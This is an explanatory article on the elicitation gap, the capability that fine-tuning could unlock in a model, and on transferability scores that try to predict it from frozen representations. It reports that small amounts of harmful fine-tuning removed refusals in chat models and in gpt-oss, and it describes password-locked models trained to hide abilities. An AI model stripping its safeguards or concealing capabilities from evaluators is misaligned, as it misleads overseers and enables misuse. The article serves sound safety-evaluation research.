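# Predicting from a Model's Representations What Fine-Tuning Could Unlock

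## The gap between what a model shows and what fine-tuning brings out

In AI safety, the elicitation gap is the difference between a model's current score on a task and the best score it reaches after further training on that task, called fine-tuning, within a stated budget. The gap can be large even when the fine-tuning is short and cheap. A developer who tests only the finished product for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or computer break-ins, may therefore miss abilities that other people could bring out by fine-tuning it.

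The direct way to measure the gap is to fine-tune the model. Older machine-learning research offers a possible shortcut. Engineers choosing a model to fine-tune developed quick numerical scores, computed from each candidate's internal activity or outputs, to estimate how well it would turn out. A safety evaluator instead needs to know what fine-tuning could bring out of a particular model, and it is not obvious that the same scores can predict that.

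### Representations, probes and fine-tuning

A large language model predicts what comes next in a piece of text, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set these weights through pretraining, a long stage of training on huge collections of text. Fine-tuning comes afterwards, and Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes it as further training on "a smaller, tailored dataset".

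In supervised fine-tuning, that dataset contains examples of correct answers, and training shifts the weights until the model's output resembles them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. With either method, a small amount of training can change the model's behavior substantially. The Stanford brief reports that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to make ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat respond to most harmful prompts.

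As a model processes an input, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. These lists are the model's representation of the input. The representation is called frozen when researchers record it without changing the model's weights. A linear probe is a simple predictor trained on these recordings. It multiplies each activation by a factor, adds up the results and uses the sum to predict a label, such as whether a piece of code contains a mistake. Training the probe changes only these factors, not the model's weights.

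In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from sequences of amino acids much as chatbots learn from text. For each pair of positions in a protein, they recorded how strongly different parts of the frozen model linked the two. These attention weights are numbers the model computes on the way to its output. They then used a probe to predict from the weights whether the two positions touch in the folded protein. On viral proteins, the probe did worse when the model had seen no viral proteins in pretraining, by 2.8 percentage points for the largest model. This small difference reflects what the models had absorbed, and measuring it required no fine-tuning.

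A transferability score is a single number meant to predict how well a model will perform a task after fine-tuning. It is computed from the model's frozen representations or outputs and some labelled examples of the task. Published scores use quite different formulas.

### Demonstrated and elicitable capability

A model's demonstrated capability on a task is its score without any training for that task. Its elicitable capability is the best score it reaches after fine-tuning within a stated budget of data and compute. The elicitation gap is the elicitable capability minus the demonstrated capability.

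The definition of the gap has to include a fine-tuning budget, and a gap quoted without one does not mean much. Suppose a model answers 30% of a test's questions correctly before fine-tuning, 55% after a small run and 70% after a large one. The gap is 25 points if the budget covers only the small run and 40 points if it covers the large one, and neither figure is more correct than the other.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured how the gap closes as fine-tuning is allowed to alter more weights. Altering just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance difference between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Altering thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The relation fit an S-shaped curve across several kinds of task and model sizes. Closing the last few percentage points may therefore require altering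 far more weights than closing the first few.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) ties the size of the budget to the effort that a motivated bad actor would make. It also concedes that there is no clear boundary, because some further way of raising the score always exists, and it calls the right amount of effort an open question. Someone therefore has to fix the budget before a forecaster has anything definite to predict.

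The measured gap also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Evaluators often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and a model with a low pass@1 can have a fairly high pass@100. The scores before and after fine-tuning have to use the same k, or part of the gap will come from the difference in attempts.

Many people use the term elicitation gap more broadly. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, applies it to everything that better testing brings out, including gains from prompts, tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in many steps). It cites the evaluation group METR for the finding that, on certain tasks, such differences in elicitation outweighed the differences between versions of a model. Evaluators cannot ignore these gains, but Redwood Research's *When does capability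 elicitation bound risk?* lists prompting with scaffolding and capability-specific fine-tuning as separate methods of elicitation. The separation is useful for forecasting because transferability scores are meant to predict the result of changing a model's weights, and prompts and tools leave the weights unchanged.

In practice the two are hard to separate, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss illustrate. gpt-oss is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and fine-tune it. Before its release in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it refused every time, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. In cybersecurity,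 fine-tuning raised scores on professional-level hacking contests only slightly, within the margin of error, and every version scored zero in simulated computer networks unless the testers gave hints.

The same laboratory used broadly the same method on the same model and found a wide gap in biology but almost none in hacking. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding a web browser. Neither helped with hacking, where the original model never refused and failed mostly through general weaknesses such as poor use of time and tools. The rise from 0% to more than 20% therefore meets the definition of an elicitation gap, but it should not be read as twenty points of new biological knowledge.

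### Elicitation and teaching

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model already has, which is usually called elicitation, or give it a new one, which is usually called teaching. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference in terms of predictive structure. In elicitation, this structure is already present in the model but hard to reach, while in teaching, training has to add it.

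A test score does not distinguish a model that lacks knowledge from one that has it but doesn't use it in its answers. Suppose two models both score zero on a set of chemistry problems with numerical answers. One has learned the chemistry but writes a general essay where the grader looks for a number, and the other has never seen the material. After a handful of worked examples, the first might solve most of the problems, while the second would still score close to zero.

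Donoway and colleagues use a toy model to explain why a latent ability can take so little information to unlock. In it, a learner has narrowed a task down to sixteen possible rules but does not know which one applies. An example that fits only one of them identifies the rule, which gives the learner as much information as the answers to four yes-or-no questions. They illustrate this with the prompt "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses. A pretrained model can produce any of them, and one example is enough to show which kind the task calls for. The toy model is meant to build intuition and proves nothing about real networks, but measurements are consistent with it. *Bits That Count* measures the information that training extracts from its examples, and reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less of it than teaching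 one to reach comparable performance.

Quick early progress during fine-tuning is weaker evidence of a latent ability than it looks. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model learns the answer format first, because format is simple, and may learn the ability itself much later or not at all. They recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across representative inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, where "reasonable" excludes prompts that supply the capability themselves, such as one that attaches a French–English dictionary to a translation task. It is hard to show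 that a model lacks a capability, because nobody can try every prompt. The researchers therefore built password-locked models, which are trained to perform badly on a task unless the prompt contains a set phrase. Because they know the capability is there, they can test whether a given method finds it.

The elicitation gap, as defined above, covers both elicitation and teaching, because it depends on how much a model can improve within a given budget and not on how it improves. Teaching can be inexpensive. Some of Maiwald and colleagues' protein models had never trained on viral sequences, so restoring their performance on viral proteins was closer to teaching than to elicitation, and even for the largest model it cost about 80 US dollars of computing time. It does require access to the missing sequences. These models are small and specialised, and a frontier chatbot would cost more, but the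 example shows that having to teach a model an ability is no reason for reassurance.

A forecaster might find a trace of a latent ability in the frozen representation. If the ability does not exist yet, the forecaster can at most hope to find some sign that the model would learn it quickly.

### Rank, level and change

Someone choosing from a catalogue of models wants to know which will do best after fine-tuning. That is a forecast of rank, and it is what transferability scores were for. An evaluator with a single model wants to know what score it will reach, which is a forecast of level, or how many points it will gain, which is a forecast of change. Only the change is the elicitation gap. Take three invented models, with the same fine-tuning budget for each:

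| Model | Score as it stands | Score after fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| B | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| C | 20% | 25% | 5 points |

Studies of ranking usually report a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how far two orderings of the same items agree. One common version, Kendall's tau, is the share of model pairs on which the two orderings agree minus the share on which they disagree. Spearman's rho compares each item's positions in the two orderings and penalises large differences more heavily. Maiwald and colleagues used rho to compare their models' ordering of protein mutations with laboratory measurements. Leaving viral proteins out of the largest model's pretraining lowered rho by an average of 0.124 over 31 sets of viral measurements.

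If someone predicts the final order of A, B and C from their current scores, the prediction is perfect, with a tau of 1. But it doesn't forecast the effect of fine-tuning, and it ranks the gains poorly. It puts A ahead of B, although B gains far more, so tau for the gains is only one third. A method can therefore have a high rank correlation with final scores and still predict almost nothing about the elicitation gap. Any score meant to predict the gap has to beat a ranking of the models by their current scores.

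A forecast of level is closer to what an evaluator needs, since subtracting the known starting score turns it into a forecast of change. The error stays the same size in points. A 10-point error looks tolerable when A's final score is 75%, but it means predicting a gain of 5 or 25 points when the actual gain is 15.

### Why evaluators want a forecast

The case for looking beyond the released model is strongest for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, that evaluators should judge such a model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. They say ordinary tests give only a lower bound on worst-case behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*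 (2026) also lists pre-release testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, among its priorities. According to *The Elicitation Game*, people have repeatedly drawn latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that missing such capabilities could lead to "catastrophic deployment decisions".

Evaluators don't fine-tune every model for every dangerous task, mostly because it takes a great deal of work. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to match an adversary with a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. They gathered public and internal biology datasets, some of which took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have, and created training data by having another model plant errors in laboratory protocols. Even so, they describe their data as small in scale and incomplete. They also lacked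 the capacity to fine-tune competing open models in the same way, and they acknowledge that their comparison therefore understates those models' worst-case capabilities. If OpenAI could not do this for a handful of rival models, smaller evaluators are unlikely to do it for each new release. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee complains that versions fine-tuned for a specific dangerous task mostly go untested, so companies underestimate their models' risks.

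The training data is itself a hazard. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for measuring what open models can do without their safeguards, uses harmless stand-in questions because a dataset of instructions for weapons of mass destruction could not be published. The paper acknowledges that these questions may overstate the danger if models are worse at the real ones. A successful fine-tuning test also leaves the tester with a more dangerous model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company kept its adversarially fine-tuned versions internal.

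By contrast, recording activations takes little compute and leaves no dangerous model behind. The data problem remains, because a transferability score still needs labelled examples of the task, though it may need fewer of them. A serious alternative is a trial run, in which the evaluator fine-tunes the model briefly, using little compute, and extrapolates to the full run. Both methods would be most useful for deciding where to run full fine-tuning tests. With gpt-oss, that would have meant predicting that fine-tuning would improve performance in biology but not in cybersecurity.

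## How transferability scores are computed

To compute a transferability score, an evaluator runs labelled examples of the task through the frozen model once, records its activations or output probabilities, and puts these and the labels into a formula.

Recording the activations takes most of the time. When Garbas, Ploner and Akbik (2024) scored language models with such formulas in *Choose Your Transformer*, passing the examples through the models took more than 98% of the running time. The formulas therefore differ less in running time than in the assumptions about fine-tuning they rely on. Most of them come from image recognition, where a model assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as breeds of dog. The recorded activations for an example are usually called its features.

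### Accuracy of a linear probe

The most direct score is the accuracy of a linear probe on examples kept out of its training. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes as a way of inspecting networks, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the probe computes

class probabilities = softmax(Wh + b)

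Here W holds one row of weights per class, b holds one constant per class, and softmax converts the resulting totals into class probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one.

Testing on held-out examples is essential because a layer can have far more features than the evaluator has examples. The first layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, have a few million features. With that many, a probe can memorise even random labels, so its accuracy on its training data is uninformative. Alain and Bengio suggest using fewer features, for instance a random subset.

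A probe's error also depends on which layer it is trained on. On ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 output classes, the error fell from 99% at the raw input to 31% at the last layer measured. Researchers who probe language models typically place one probe after each layer, as *LPASS* (2025) describes, and train each to predict a simple property, such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

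A probe can reach high accuracy even if the model has learned nothing relevant. Alain and Bengio also probed a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits. Its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, because random transformations of an image can make digits easier to separate. An evaluator should therefore run the same probe on an untrained copy of the model, or at least on the raw input, before treating high accuracy as evidence of learning.

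Engineers soon used probes to choose between models. *Which Model to Transfer?* (2020) ranks candidates by probe accuracy. *SHiFT* (2022), a paper on a search engine for pretrained models, notes that many regard this as the standard method for searches that take the new task into account. Probe accuracy is one of the slower scores to compute, because the probe must be trained and its settings, such as the learning rate, tuned. On a set of 11,500 tweets about airlines, Garbas and colleagues needed 498 seconds to fine-tune BERT-base, a small language model, 260 seconds to train a probe on it, and 28 seconds to compute the H-score, which is described below.

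Probe accuracy is limited as a score because it is measured on features that fine-tuning will change. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) argue in *Occam's model* that small changes to a representation during fine-tuning can greatly affect accuracy. They prefer to measure how close the features are to an arrangement that is easy to classify. Two models with the same probe accuracy may be at very different distances from such an arrangement.

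### Nearest-neighbour accuracy

A nearest-neighbour score needs no training at all. It labels each test example by looking at the labelled examples whose features are most similar. Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, split the labelled data 80/20. For each example in the smaller part, they found the 200 most similar examples in the larger part and used their labels to predict its label. The score is the share of correct predictions. They measured similarity by the cosine:

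similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two feature vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths removes the effect of their overall size.

The technique was already a common way to judge models trained without labels. *Which Model to Transfer?* compared it with the linear probe in 2020. *How to Determine the Most Powerful Pre-trained Language Model*, a 2023 survey by Bai, Zhang and colleagues, credits a 2021 paper by Puigcerver and colleagues with a version that classifies each example using all the others.

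The score works only if examples with the same label lie close together. A class split into several separate clumps may still get a good nearest-neighbour score, even if a linear probe can't separate it from other classes with a straight boundary. The score is likely to be poor where a linear probe succeeds if only a few features out of thousands carry the useful information, because the cosine includes every feature, whereas a probe can learn to ignore the irrelevant ones. Bai and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour scores for language models improved when they first reduced the number of features.

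Using 200 neighbours also requires plenty of data. An evaluator with 100 examples of a dangerous task would have to use far fewer neighbours, which would make each prediction noisier.

### H-score

The H-score compares the spread between classes with the total spread of the features. Its mathematics goes back to work on correlation by Hirschfeld in 1935, Gebelein in 1941 and Rényi in 1959. According to *Exploiting Task Relationships in Continual Learning via Transferability-Aware Task Embeddings* (2025), Huang and colleagues introduced the score itself in 2019 to measure how informative features are. Bao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Transferability in Task Transfer Learning*, turned it into a transferability score, which they had first presented at a conference in 2019. The formula is

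H = tr( cov(f)⁻¹ · cov(E[f | Y]) )

The term cov(f) is the covariance of the features f, a table of how much each feature varies and how much each pair varies together. E[f | Y] replaces each example's features with the average for its class Y, so the second covariance measures only how far apart the class averages are. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal of the resulting table.

With a single feature, the H-score is the variance between classes divided by the total variance. Suppose two examples of class A have the values 1 and 3, and two of class B have 7 and 9. The class averages are 2 and 8, and the overall average is 5. The variance between classes is 9 and the total variance is 10, so the H-score is 0.9. If A instead has the values 1 and 9, and B has 3 and 7, both class averages are 5 and the H-score is 0, even though the A values lie on the outside and the B values on the inside. The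 H-score misses such patterns because it detects only differences between class averages.

With many features, the inverse of cov(f) corrects for redundancy, so ten copies of one useful feature count only once. Computing the score takes time proportional to the number of examples times the square of the number of features.

Bao and colleagues derived the formula from the log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability a classifier gives to the correct label. They showed that, with the features fixed, the lowest achievable log loss is approximately a constant minus H if the statistical link between inputs and labels is weak. *PACTran* (2022) argues that this approximation effectively replaces the log loss with least squares, which engineers rarely use to train classifiers. The interpretation is also exact only if the retrained layers are linear. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this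 and rely on experiments to justify using the score for ordinary fine-tuning.

Small samples cause a more practical problem. When features outnumber examples, some combination of features will separate the classes by coincidence. Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2021), in *Newer is not always better*, simulated data with 1,000 features and ten classes, and found that the H-score from a small sample could be about 75 times its true value. They fixed this by replacing the measured covariance Σ with a blend:

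Σ_α = (1 − α)Σ + ασI

The second part describes an artificial case with uncorrelated features that all have the same variance σ. A formula calculates α directly from the data. The method also multiplies the between-class covariance by (1 − α). Language models often have thousands of features per layer, so an evaluator with a few hundred examples should use this version.

### LEEP

LEEP (log expected empirical prediction) uses the model's outputs instead of its internal features. It measures how well the model's original classes predict the labels of the new task. Its predecessor, the negative conditional entropy from *Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks* (Tran, Nguyen and Hassner, 2019), compares two sets of labels for the same inputs and measures how much uncertainty remains about the second label once the first is known. *LEEP* (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues,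 2020) replaced the first set of labels with the probabilities a trained model outputs.

The calculation has three steps. First, the evaluator runs each example through the model and records the probability it gives to each of its original classes. Second, they use the new labels to estimate P(y | z), the probability of new label y given original class z. Third, they combine the two into a prediction for each example and average the logarithms of the probabilities given to the correct labels:

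LEEP = (1/n) Σᵢ log [ Σ_z P(yᵢ | z) · pᵢ(z) ]

Here n is the number of examples, yᵢ is the correct label of example i, and pᵢ(z) is the probability the model gives to original class z for that example.

A case with two original classes and four examples is small enough to work by hand:

| Example | Probability of class 1 | Probability of class 2 | New label | Prediction for the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
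| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | A | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | A | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | B | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | B | 0.78 |

The probabilities for class 1 add up to 2.0, of which 1.7 comes from examples labelled A, so P(A | 1) is 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85. For class 2 the total is also 2.0, but only 0.3 comes from examples labelled A, so P(A | 2) is 0.15. The prediction of A for the first example is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78, and for the second it is 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.71. The calculations for examples 3 and 4 mirror these.

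The natural logarithms of 0.78 and 0.71 are about −0.248 and −0.342, and their average, the LEEP score, is about −0.295. A model that always gave both classes a probability of 0.5 would score log 0.5, or about −0.693, which is the chance level. The best possible score is zero.

The original classes need not be related in meaning to the new ones. Class 1 could be "bicycle" and A could be a type of tumour, as long as the model's outputs differ consistently between A and B. If each input in the example were labelled with its most probable original class, those labels would separate A from B perfectly, and LEEP's forerunner, the negative conditional entropy, would be zero, its maximum. LEEP is lower because it takes account of the model's uncertainty.

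The score takes a single pass through the data and almost no further computation. However, it misses any information in the features that the output layer discards. A later variant, N-LEEP, reduces this problem by clustering the features and using the clusters in place of the original classes.

LEEP scores are hard to compare across tasks. A chance-level score is −0.693 with two equally common labels but about −4.6 with a hundred. Ibrahim and colleagues found that LEEP and the negative conditional entropy both shift with the number of classes and with how unevenly examples are divided among them. When an evaluator scores one model on several dangerous tasks, a difference in LEEP between biology and hacking, for example, could come from how the two tests were built.

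### LogME

LogME, the logarithm of maximum evidence, measures how well a linear model on the features explains the labels, without relying on a single best fit. *LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the score to handle models that LEEP could not, including language models, and tasks where the label is a quantity instead of a class.

They begin by supposing that each label equals a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. An ordinary fit would find the best weights w and report how probable they make the labels. With many features, though, some set of weights will fit almost anything. LogME instead averages over every possible set of weights, which gives a quantity that statisticians call the evidence:

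p(y | F) = ∫ p(y | F, w) p(w) dw

F is the table of features and y is the list of labels. p(w) is a bell curve centred on zero, so large weights count for less. The evidence is high when many reasonable sets of weights fit the labels fairly well, and low when only a few precisely chosen sets fit, because those few contribute little to the average.

The integral has an exact solution. Let α control how narrow the bell curve for the weights is and let β control how small the noise is. For n examples with D features, the logarithm of the evidence is

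(n/2) log β + (D/2) log α − (n/2) log 2π − (β/2)‖Fm − y‖² − (α/2)‖m‖² − ½ log |A|

where A = αI + βFᵀF and m = βA⁻¹Fᵀy. The vector m is the best compromise between fitting the labels and keeping the weights small. The fourth term penalises its errors and the fifth its size. The last term, together with the one containing log α, penalises fits that only work if the weights are set very precisely. The algorithm adjusts α and β until the total is as high as possible, which took no more than three rounds in practice, and divides the result by n.

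For a task with several classes, You and colleagues make one column of ones and zeros for each class, treat each column as a quantity to predict, and average the results. They do this because the exact calculation for classes has no closed formula, even though class membership is not a quantity with bell-shaped noise.

LogME is much faster than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 on a set of aircraft pictures took 161,000 seconds, including the search for good training settings, while LogME took 50 seconds, about 3,200 times less. This somewhat overstates the speedup, because the search covered 49 combinations of settings. A single run would take roughly 3,300 seconds, about 65 times as long as LogME. For a small language model, the full search took 100,200 seconds and LogME took 1,157, including 1,130 to record the features.

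Kaichao You and colleagues point out that LogME uses only the representation from before fine-tuning, and they leave studying how it changes during training to future work.

### LEAD and other simulations of training

Later scores are meant to estimate how training would change the model. The first of these, SFDA (2022) and PED (2023), simulate training by applying a linear transformation to the features that pushes the classes apart, and then score the result. *LEAD* (Hu, Li et al., 2024), a paper on choosing image models, argues that real fine-tuning differs from this because it aims to bring the outputs closer to the correct labels rather than to separate the features, and because its effect on the network is not linear.

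LEAD works with the logits, the raw class scores that a model converts into probabilities. It describes their movement during training with a differential equation, using an approximation for very wide networks (the neural tangent kernel, which the next section explains). The solution gives each example's expected logits after training time t:

logits(t) = (1 − e^(−ηλt)) · y + e^(−ηλt) · logits(0)

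The vector y has a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, η is the learning rate, and λ measures how fast the network learns examples of that class. At t = 0 the formula gives the starting logits, and as t grows the logits approach the correct answer.

Hu and colleagues get the starting logits by training a simple classifier, a support vector machine, on the frozen features. They estimate λ separately for each class from 64 examples, by calculating how the network's outputs would respond to small changes in its weights. They then use the formula to move the logits forward, and take the log loss of the new logits as the score. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, these steps took 45 seconds, in addition to the 420 seconds needed to record the features.

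An invented example shows how the formula can reverse a ranking based on the frozen model. Model P starts with a logit of 0.4 for the correct class but learns slowly, with ηλt = 0.1. Model Q starts at 0.2 and learns faster, with ηλt = 0.5. Under the formula, P's logit rises to about 0.46 and Q's to about 0.51, so Q overtakes P.

In principle this is closer to what an elicitation forecast needs, because t is proportional to the number of training updates and could represent the fine-tuning budget. But Hu and colleagues use one standard value of t because it ranks models well. They report that at ten times that value, all the models come so close to the correct labels that the score can hardly distinguish them. The formula also assumes that every model will converge to the correct labels on the labelled examples, and that models differ only in how fast they do so. It does not estimate how well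 a model will do on new examples.

Simulations can fail with very little data. With two or five examples per class, PED separated the classes perfectly for every image model trained with labels, so these models all got the same score and PED could not rank them.

### Rankings and levels

Singh and colleagues define the problem purely as ranking, where one model should score higher than another exactly when it does better after fine-tuning. This definition doesn't require the number itself to have a meaning, and for several scores it has none.

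| Score | What the number is | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Share of held-out examples labelled correctly | A level, for the model with only a new final layer |
| Nearest neighbours | Share of held-out examples labelled correctly | A level, for a classifier that compares frozen features |
| H-score | Ratio of spreads, at most the number of classes minus one | A ranking |
| LEEP | Average log-probability of the correct label | A minimum level of fit for a retrained final layer |
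| LogME | Average log-evidence per label, which can be above zero | A ranking |
| LEAD | Log loss after a nominal training time | A ranking |

LogME can rank models correctly while revealing little about how accurate they will be. On the aircraft pictures, You and colleagues fine-tuned four models trained without labels and got accuracies between 81.68% and 88.10%. The models' LogME scores ran from 0.934 to 0.950 and put them in the right order, but nobody could have predicted from 0.934 that the lowest-scoring model would reach about 82%. *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness* (2023) criticizes such scores for the same reason and offers an upper limit on the log loss instead. If that limit is 1 on a task with 100 classes, the model typically gives the correct class a probability of at least 37%, compared with 1% for chance.

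LEEP is a partial exception, because Nguyen and colleagues proved that a retrained final layer can fit the labelled examples at least as well as the LEEP score indicates, if the possible final layers include LEEP's own simple predictor. In the worked example, the score of −0.295 corresponds to a typical probability of about 74% for the correct label. The guarantee covers only the examples used to calculate the score, and a final layer that has memorised them may do worse on others.

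Probe accuracy is the easiest score for an evaluator to interpret. Training a new final layer is a very limited form of fine-tuning, so the probe's accuracy is the elicitable capability when the budget allows only that training. Subtracting the accuracy of the model's own answers to the same questions gives the elicitation gap for that budget. A high result is a reason for concern, but a low one does not show that the model is safe, because the probe does not measure how much a larger budget would add.

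Some studies of these scores also try to predict the benefit of transfer, which is not the same as the elicitation gap. Sorkhei and colleagues define relative performance as (P − R)/P, where P is the final accuracy of the pretrained model and R is the accuracy of the same network trained on the task from random weights. If P is 80% and R is 60%, relative performance is 0.25. Both accuracies are measured after training on the task, so the formula does not include the pretrained model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

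### What changes for a model that writes long answers

All of these scores need labels that are numbers or come from a fixed set, which excludes outputs such as an explanation of how to repair a failed experiment. Bai and colleagues say text generation is hard to score because outputs vary in length and many different outputs can be correct. Garbas and colleagues state that the H-score and LogME cannot be used to choose a large language model for generating text. You and colleagues did apply LogME to language models, but on classification tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

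LEEP has a further difficulty because a language model has no original classes in the usual sense. One could treat tokens (words or pieces of words) as the classes, since the model outputs a probability for each token that might come next. But there are tens of thousands of tokens, so with a few hundred examples, many would be probable in only one or two, and the estimates of P(y | z) would mostly reflect coincidence.

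The usual workaround is to turn the task into classification. For OpenAI's laboratory protocols with planted errors, the question could be "does this protocol contain an error?", which has two possible answers. A score computed on that question predicts how well the model could learn to recognise faulty protocols. Writing a working protocol is a different ability, and a model might be good at recognising faulty ones long before it can do this.

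Another option is to break a complicated output into small pieces. For models that produce images, Bao and colleagues reduced the output to a palette of 16 colours, computed an H-score for each pixel and averaged the scores. The equivalent for text would be to predict each token of a reference answer, but that would count a correct answer as wrong if it used different words.

Bai and colleagues identify one family of methods that works for any type of task, including generation. The evaluator fine-tunes a single reference model on the task and measures how similar each candidate's representations are to the reference model's. This saves time when there are many candidates. For a dangerous capability, it defeats much of the purpose because someone must first build a model that has the capability.

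The evaluator also has to choose which layers of the model to record. Fine-tuning for classification normally attaches the new output to the last layer, but that layer's features are often specialised for the original training task. Garbas and colleagues compared the last layer, the best-scoring layer and the average of all layers for 20 language models. Averaging raised the H-score's correlation with the fine-tuned results from 0.65 to 0.88, so the choice of layer can matter more than the choice of formula. They recommend averaging rather than using the best layer because it works about as well and needs only one calculation.

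Each layer also produces a separate list of activations for every token. Bai and colleagues used the first token, a special marker that models such as BERT use to summarise the whole input. This does not work for a typical chatbot, which processes text from left to right, because its activations at the first token contain no information about the rest of the prompt. It is more sensible to use the last token of the question or an average over all tokens.

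Even then, the recording stops before the model begins to answer. A model that solves problems by writing out its reasoning does much of its computation after that point, and features taken from the question alone may miss it. Recording during the answer requires choosing whose answer to use. A reference answer gives the model information it might not have found itself, and the model's own attempt may contain little trace of an ability it does not yet show.

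For hacking tasks, often the only available label is whether an attempt succeeded. An evaluator can train a probe to predict success from the model's features, but the probe will learn which tasks the model can solve now. If the model fails every time, all the labels are the same and the probe can't learn anything from them.

The remaining requirement is labelled examples of the dangerous task itself. *Benchmarking Transferability* (Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh, 2025) lists this dependence on labels as a general limitation of existing scores and proposes a way around it. The model guesses the labels, then trains on its guesses for two passes through the data. The score depends on how far the model's weights move, with less movement counting as better. The paper tests this method on image classifiers.

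For dangerous capabilities, the method would not need correct answers, but it would still need the questions, which can be sensitive too. It also requires training, so it loses part of the advantage of leaving the model unchanged. Because the model trains on its own guesses, a small movement could mean either that it can already do the task or that it is consistently wrong.

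## What theory says a frozen representation can reveal

All the scores above are computed from the model before fine-tuning, so they can work only if that starting point largely determines what training will do. Mathematical theory gives a reason to expect this when fine-tuning changes the weights very little, and it also shows what a score based on frozen activations leaves out.

### Fine-tuning as a small step

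Let f(x) be a model's output for an input x, such as the number it assigns to the answer "yes". The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much that output would change for a small change in each weight. If training moves the weights from θ₀ to nearby values θ, the new output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Training on an example x′ moves the weights along that example's gradient. The effect on another input x depends on how well the two gradients line up, which the neural tangent kernel measures:

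K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Suppose a model has only two weights, and its output on a training example has the gradient (1, 2). The example's kernel value with itself is 5. Its kernel value is 4 with a question whose gradient is (2, 1), and 0 with a question whose gradient is (2, −1). A small training step that raises the output on the example by 0.05 will therefore raise the output on the first question by 0.04 and leave the output on the second unchanged.

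If the gradients stay the same throughout training, the kernel also gives the end result. For a model trained until it fits its examples, the formula in Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, amounts to

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f(X; θ₀))

Here X stands for the training inputs and y for their correct outputs. The last bracket contains the model's current errors on the training examples, and the kernel terms determine how much correcting them will change the answer to x. An evaluator can calculate the whole right-hand side before any training. LEAD's estimate of how fast a network learns each class comes from the same kernel.

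A linear probe is the case in which only the last layer is trained. Its output is w · h(x), where h(x) is the frozen representation and w is the probe's weight vector. The output's gradient with respect to w is h(x), so the kernel becomes h(x) · h(x′), the similarity of two frozen representations.

When fine-tuning also changes earlier layers, each layer adds a term to the kernel. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) writes the full kernel as the sum of these terms. A score computed from last-layer activations uses only one of them, and the others require gradients, which take more computation and memory. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that even the full kernel, which can include directions from the hidden weights, treats those directions as fixed. It therefore cannot describe a model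 that learns new features during training.

### Tests on language models

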